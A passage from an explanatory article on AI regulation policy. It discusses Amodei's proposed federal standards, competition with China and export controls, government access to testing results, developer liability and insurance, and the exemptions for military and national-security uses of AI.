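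Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Stricter state laws would protect the public if federal law is too lax. But if many states could each block a model, the most cautious state could decide for the whole country, which is the unilateralist's curse applied to vetoes.

### Competition with China

If the United States slowed AI development and China did not, Chinese companies might catch up and build the dangerous models instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* accepts that any plan to slow AI therefore needs a policy on China. Trump has cited the same risk to argue for lighter rules.

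Amodei thinks the United States can tolerate some delay because its models are usually ahead, though rarely by more than six to 12 months. If every day of waiting shortened that lead by a day, two to six waits of 60 to 90 days would eliminate it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since companies could keep working with older models.

He also wants to slow China down by blocking exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and acting against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. These controls would give American companies more time, but they depend on a government willing to keep them. Hendrix reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, found it baffling that the administration had loosened controls on chip sales to China while cutting off even close allies from Anthropic's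 models.

The other option is a deal in which both countries slow down and can check on each other. Export controls might help bring China into negotiations, because the United States could offer to relax them. But they might also convince China that the United States only wants to stay ahead. Even without a deal, domestic rules can prevent accidents at American companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed that such rules were needed. The China objection is much stronger against a long pause than against safety tests that take a few weeks.

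### Who could find out, stop a model and pay

Under any of these rules except a ban, companies would still decide which models to start building and would pay for them. Amodei's plan would end their sole right to approve training and release. Public officials could learn much more than they do now, especially about models that a company uses only internally. The public might learn less, because evaluators would have to protect trade secrets and, under the June order, the government tests cyber abilities through a classified process. A legislature would need its own access to the results to know whether officials were doing their job.

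Neither the European Union nor the US government can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so officials would have to decide whether to stop a model before its developer published the weights.

Liability is the largest gap. None of the three laws in the table creates a fund for victims or makes developers buy insurance against a catastrophe. Amodei wants companies to remain liable under ordinary law even if they followed every safety rule, which would give them a reason to deal with dangers the rules missed. Under a bill from Representative Sam Liccardo of California, by contrast, a model that met federal best practices for a category of risk would be protected from liability under state law for that category.

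Amodei also wants courts to divide responsibility by fault. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, and a court finds the criminal 90 percent responsible and the developer 10 percent. If each owes only their own share and the criminal has no money, the victims recover a tenth of their losses. In a large enough disaster, the developer could not pay even its share, which is the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to price the risk.

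European victims will have a somewhat better chance of compensation. Under a revised directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive does not cover harm to businesses, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

The rules also leave out most of what governments do with AI. The European Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's and New York's laws regulate developers, and neither state can control how the Pentagon uses a model. Even if Congress adopted all five of Amodei's principles, an agency could buy a fully tested model and use it for the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic's terms excluded. Congress would have to pass a separate law to settle whether agencies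 may do this.
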